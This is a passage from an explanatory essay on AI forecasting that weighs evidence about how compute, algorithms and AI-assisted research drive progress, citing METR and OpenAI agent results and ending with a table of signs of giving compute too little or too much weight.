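METR found independent evidence for the general point in March 2026, when it reported that the people who maintain software projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in a popular programming benchmark. METR (2026) also warns that the length of task AI can complete depends on the kind of work. It is 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen than for software and research, and only about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen. Developers can select and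 practise on tasks that a computer can score automatically, but much real work can't be scored that way.

Nobody appears to have answered Naam directly, although the commentator Hanania has repeated his chart with approval. The data allow a less gloomy interpretation. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, OpenAI cautions that its staff may have given agents different kinds of tasks as the agents improved. If the tasks are now harder, the success rate will understate the improvement. The success rate also varies widely by task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

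The choice of an 80% success rate also matters. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. Had Naam used a 50% success rate, the answer would have been closer to two hours than to 16 minutes. An 80% standard is sensible for work that nobody will check, but a researcher who can quickly spot a bad result may gain a lot from an agent that fails half the time.

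Other evidence from late 2026 points towards faster progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had greatly underestimated progress. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, describes METR's investigation inside Anthropic, published before Naam's essay. METR estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI systems' help with research probably caused most of the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, compute may have caused some of what METR attributes to AI assistance.

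Even if Naam is right, he has shown only that a given increase in effective compute improves practical work less than it improves test scores. That would excuse a low forecast of AI's usefulness, but it wouldn't change compute's share of the credit for AI progress, because the practical gains from better algorithms would be smaller in the same way.

### Signs of too little weight and too much

A person's reasons usually reveal more than their forecast does. These questions can help to tell a sound judgement from an error in either direction:

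| Question | Sign of too little weight | Sign of too much weight |
|---|---|---|
| What method will use the compute? | They ignore measurements showing that a known method still improves with scale | They can't name a method but expect scale to provide one |
| Which compute are they counting? | Only the pre-training run | Every new data centre, as if none of them served customers |
| What would their forecast cost? | They keep budgets near today's level without giving a reason | They project a training run that nobody could pay for |
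| What do they conclude from a cheap model? | Developers will stop wanting chips | The saving must have come from better chips |
| What counts as progress? | They dismiss a large gain in scores because some jobs are still too hard | They treat a test score as proof that the system can do the job |

People's reactions to news can also show whether they give compute too little or too much weight. Suppose Ivan read Epoch AI's 2025 estimate that GPT-5 had probably needed less training compute than GPT-4.5, and reasonably decided that compute mattered less than he had thought. In 2026 he reads that pre-training is improving seven times as fast as before, and that OpenAI partly credits its investment in compute. If he dismisses this as a company promoting its own spending, but accepted the earlier estimate without question, he is probably underweighting compute. Julia makes the opposite mistake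 if she immediately accepts the 2026 claim but still insists that Epoch AI must have been wrong about GPT-5.
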